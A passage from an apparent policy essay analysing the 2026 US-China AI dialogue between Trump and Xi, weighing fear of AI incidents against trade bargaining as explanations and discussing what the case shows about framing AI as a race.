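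Fear of incidents explains the timing better. The AI agreement became much more specific between May and September, as reports of breaches accumulated. Chinese officials also expressed worry publicly. The week before the summit, security minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". But if both governments had been very frightened, they would probably have agreed within two months on who answers the phone. Trump's "hoax" remark also suggests that he did not share the fear, though Bessent may have.

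Trade bargaining best explains why the presidents met so often. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, forestall new American tariffs and export controls, and gain time. Bessent handled both trade and AI for Washington, and each summit covered both. If those were its aims, Beijing had good reason to accept an AI dialogue that required it to give up nothing and kept Trump interested in the relationship. Trade bargaining explains the content of the AI agreement less well, because the two governments could have shown goodwill in other ways, such as through soybean purchases.

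The explanations are compatible. The meetings probably happened because of trade, and once they were scheduled, the incidents gave officials something specific to propose on AI.

### What one case can support

The 2026 talks show that race language does not rule out cooperation on AI. Trump promised the United Nations that America would keep racing and agreed to the dialogue within days.

The talks cannot show that calling AI a race did no harm, because nobody can observe the same year under a president who never did so. It may have done some, since Trump gave American leadership as his reason for not wanting more guardrails, which is how race framing works under the pessimistic hypothesis. But he might have opposed them anyway, since he dislikes regulation in many industries. Trump used harsher language than Biden and agreed to more, but this does not settle the matter, because models had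 become more dangerous in the two years between and Trump wanted a trade deal.

The talks are also a weak test of whether either government would slow down. Even two governments committed to winning the race would want to avoid an accidental war, so they could agree to everything the two presidents announced. A proposal to slow both countries down, such as a shared waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor, would be a harder test, but neither government is known to have made one at these meetings.

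The Miami meeting may help to distinguish between the explanations for the AI talks. It will take place at a G20 summit, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new agreement on AI will probably be between the United States and China alone. Trump and Xi also have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce. Trade bargaining would look like a poor explanation for the talks if the truce collapsed but officials kept the incident channel running, and a good one if the truce held but the channel still had no staff or thresholds by the spring.
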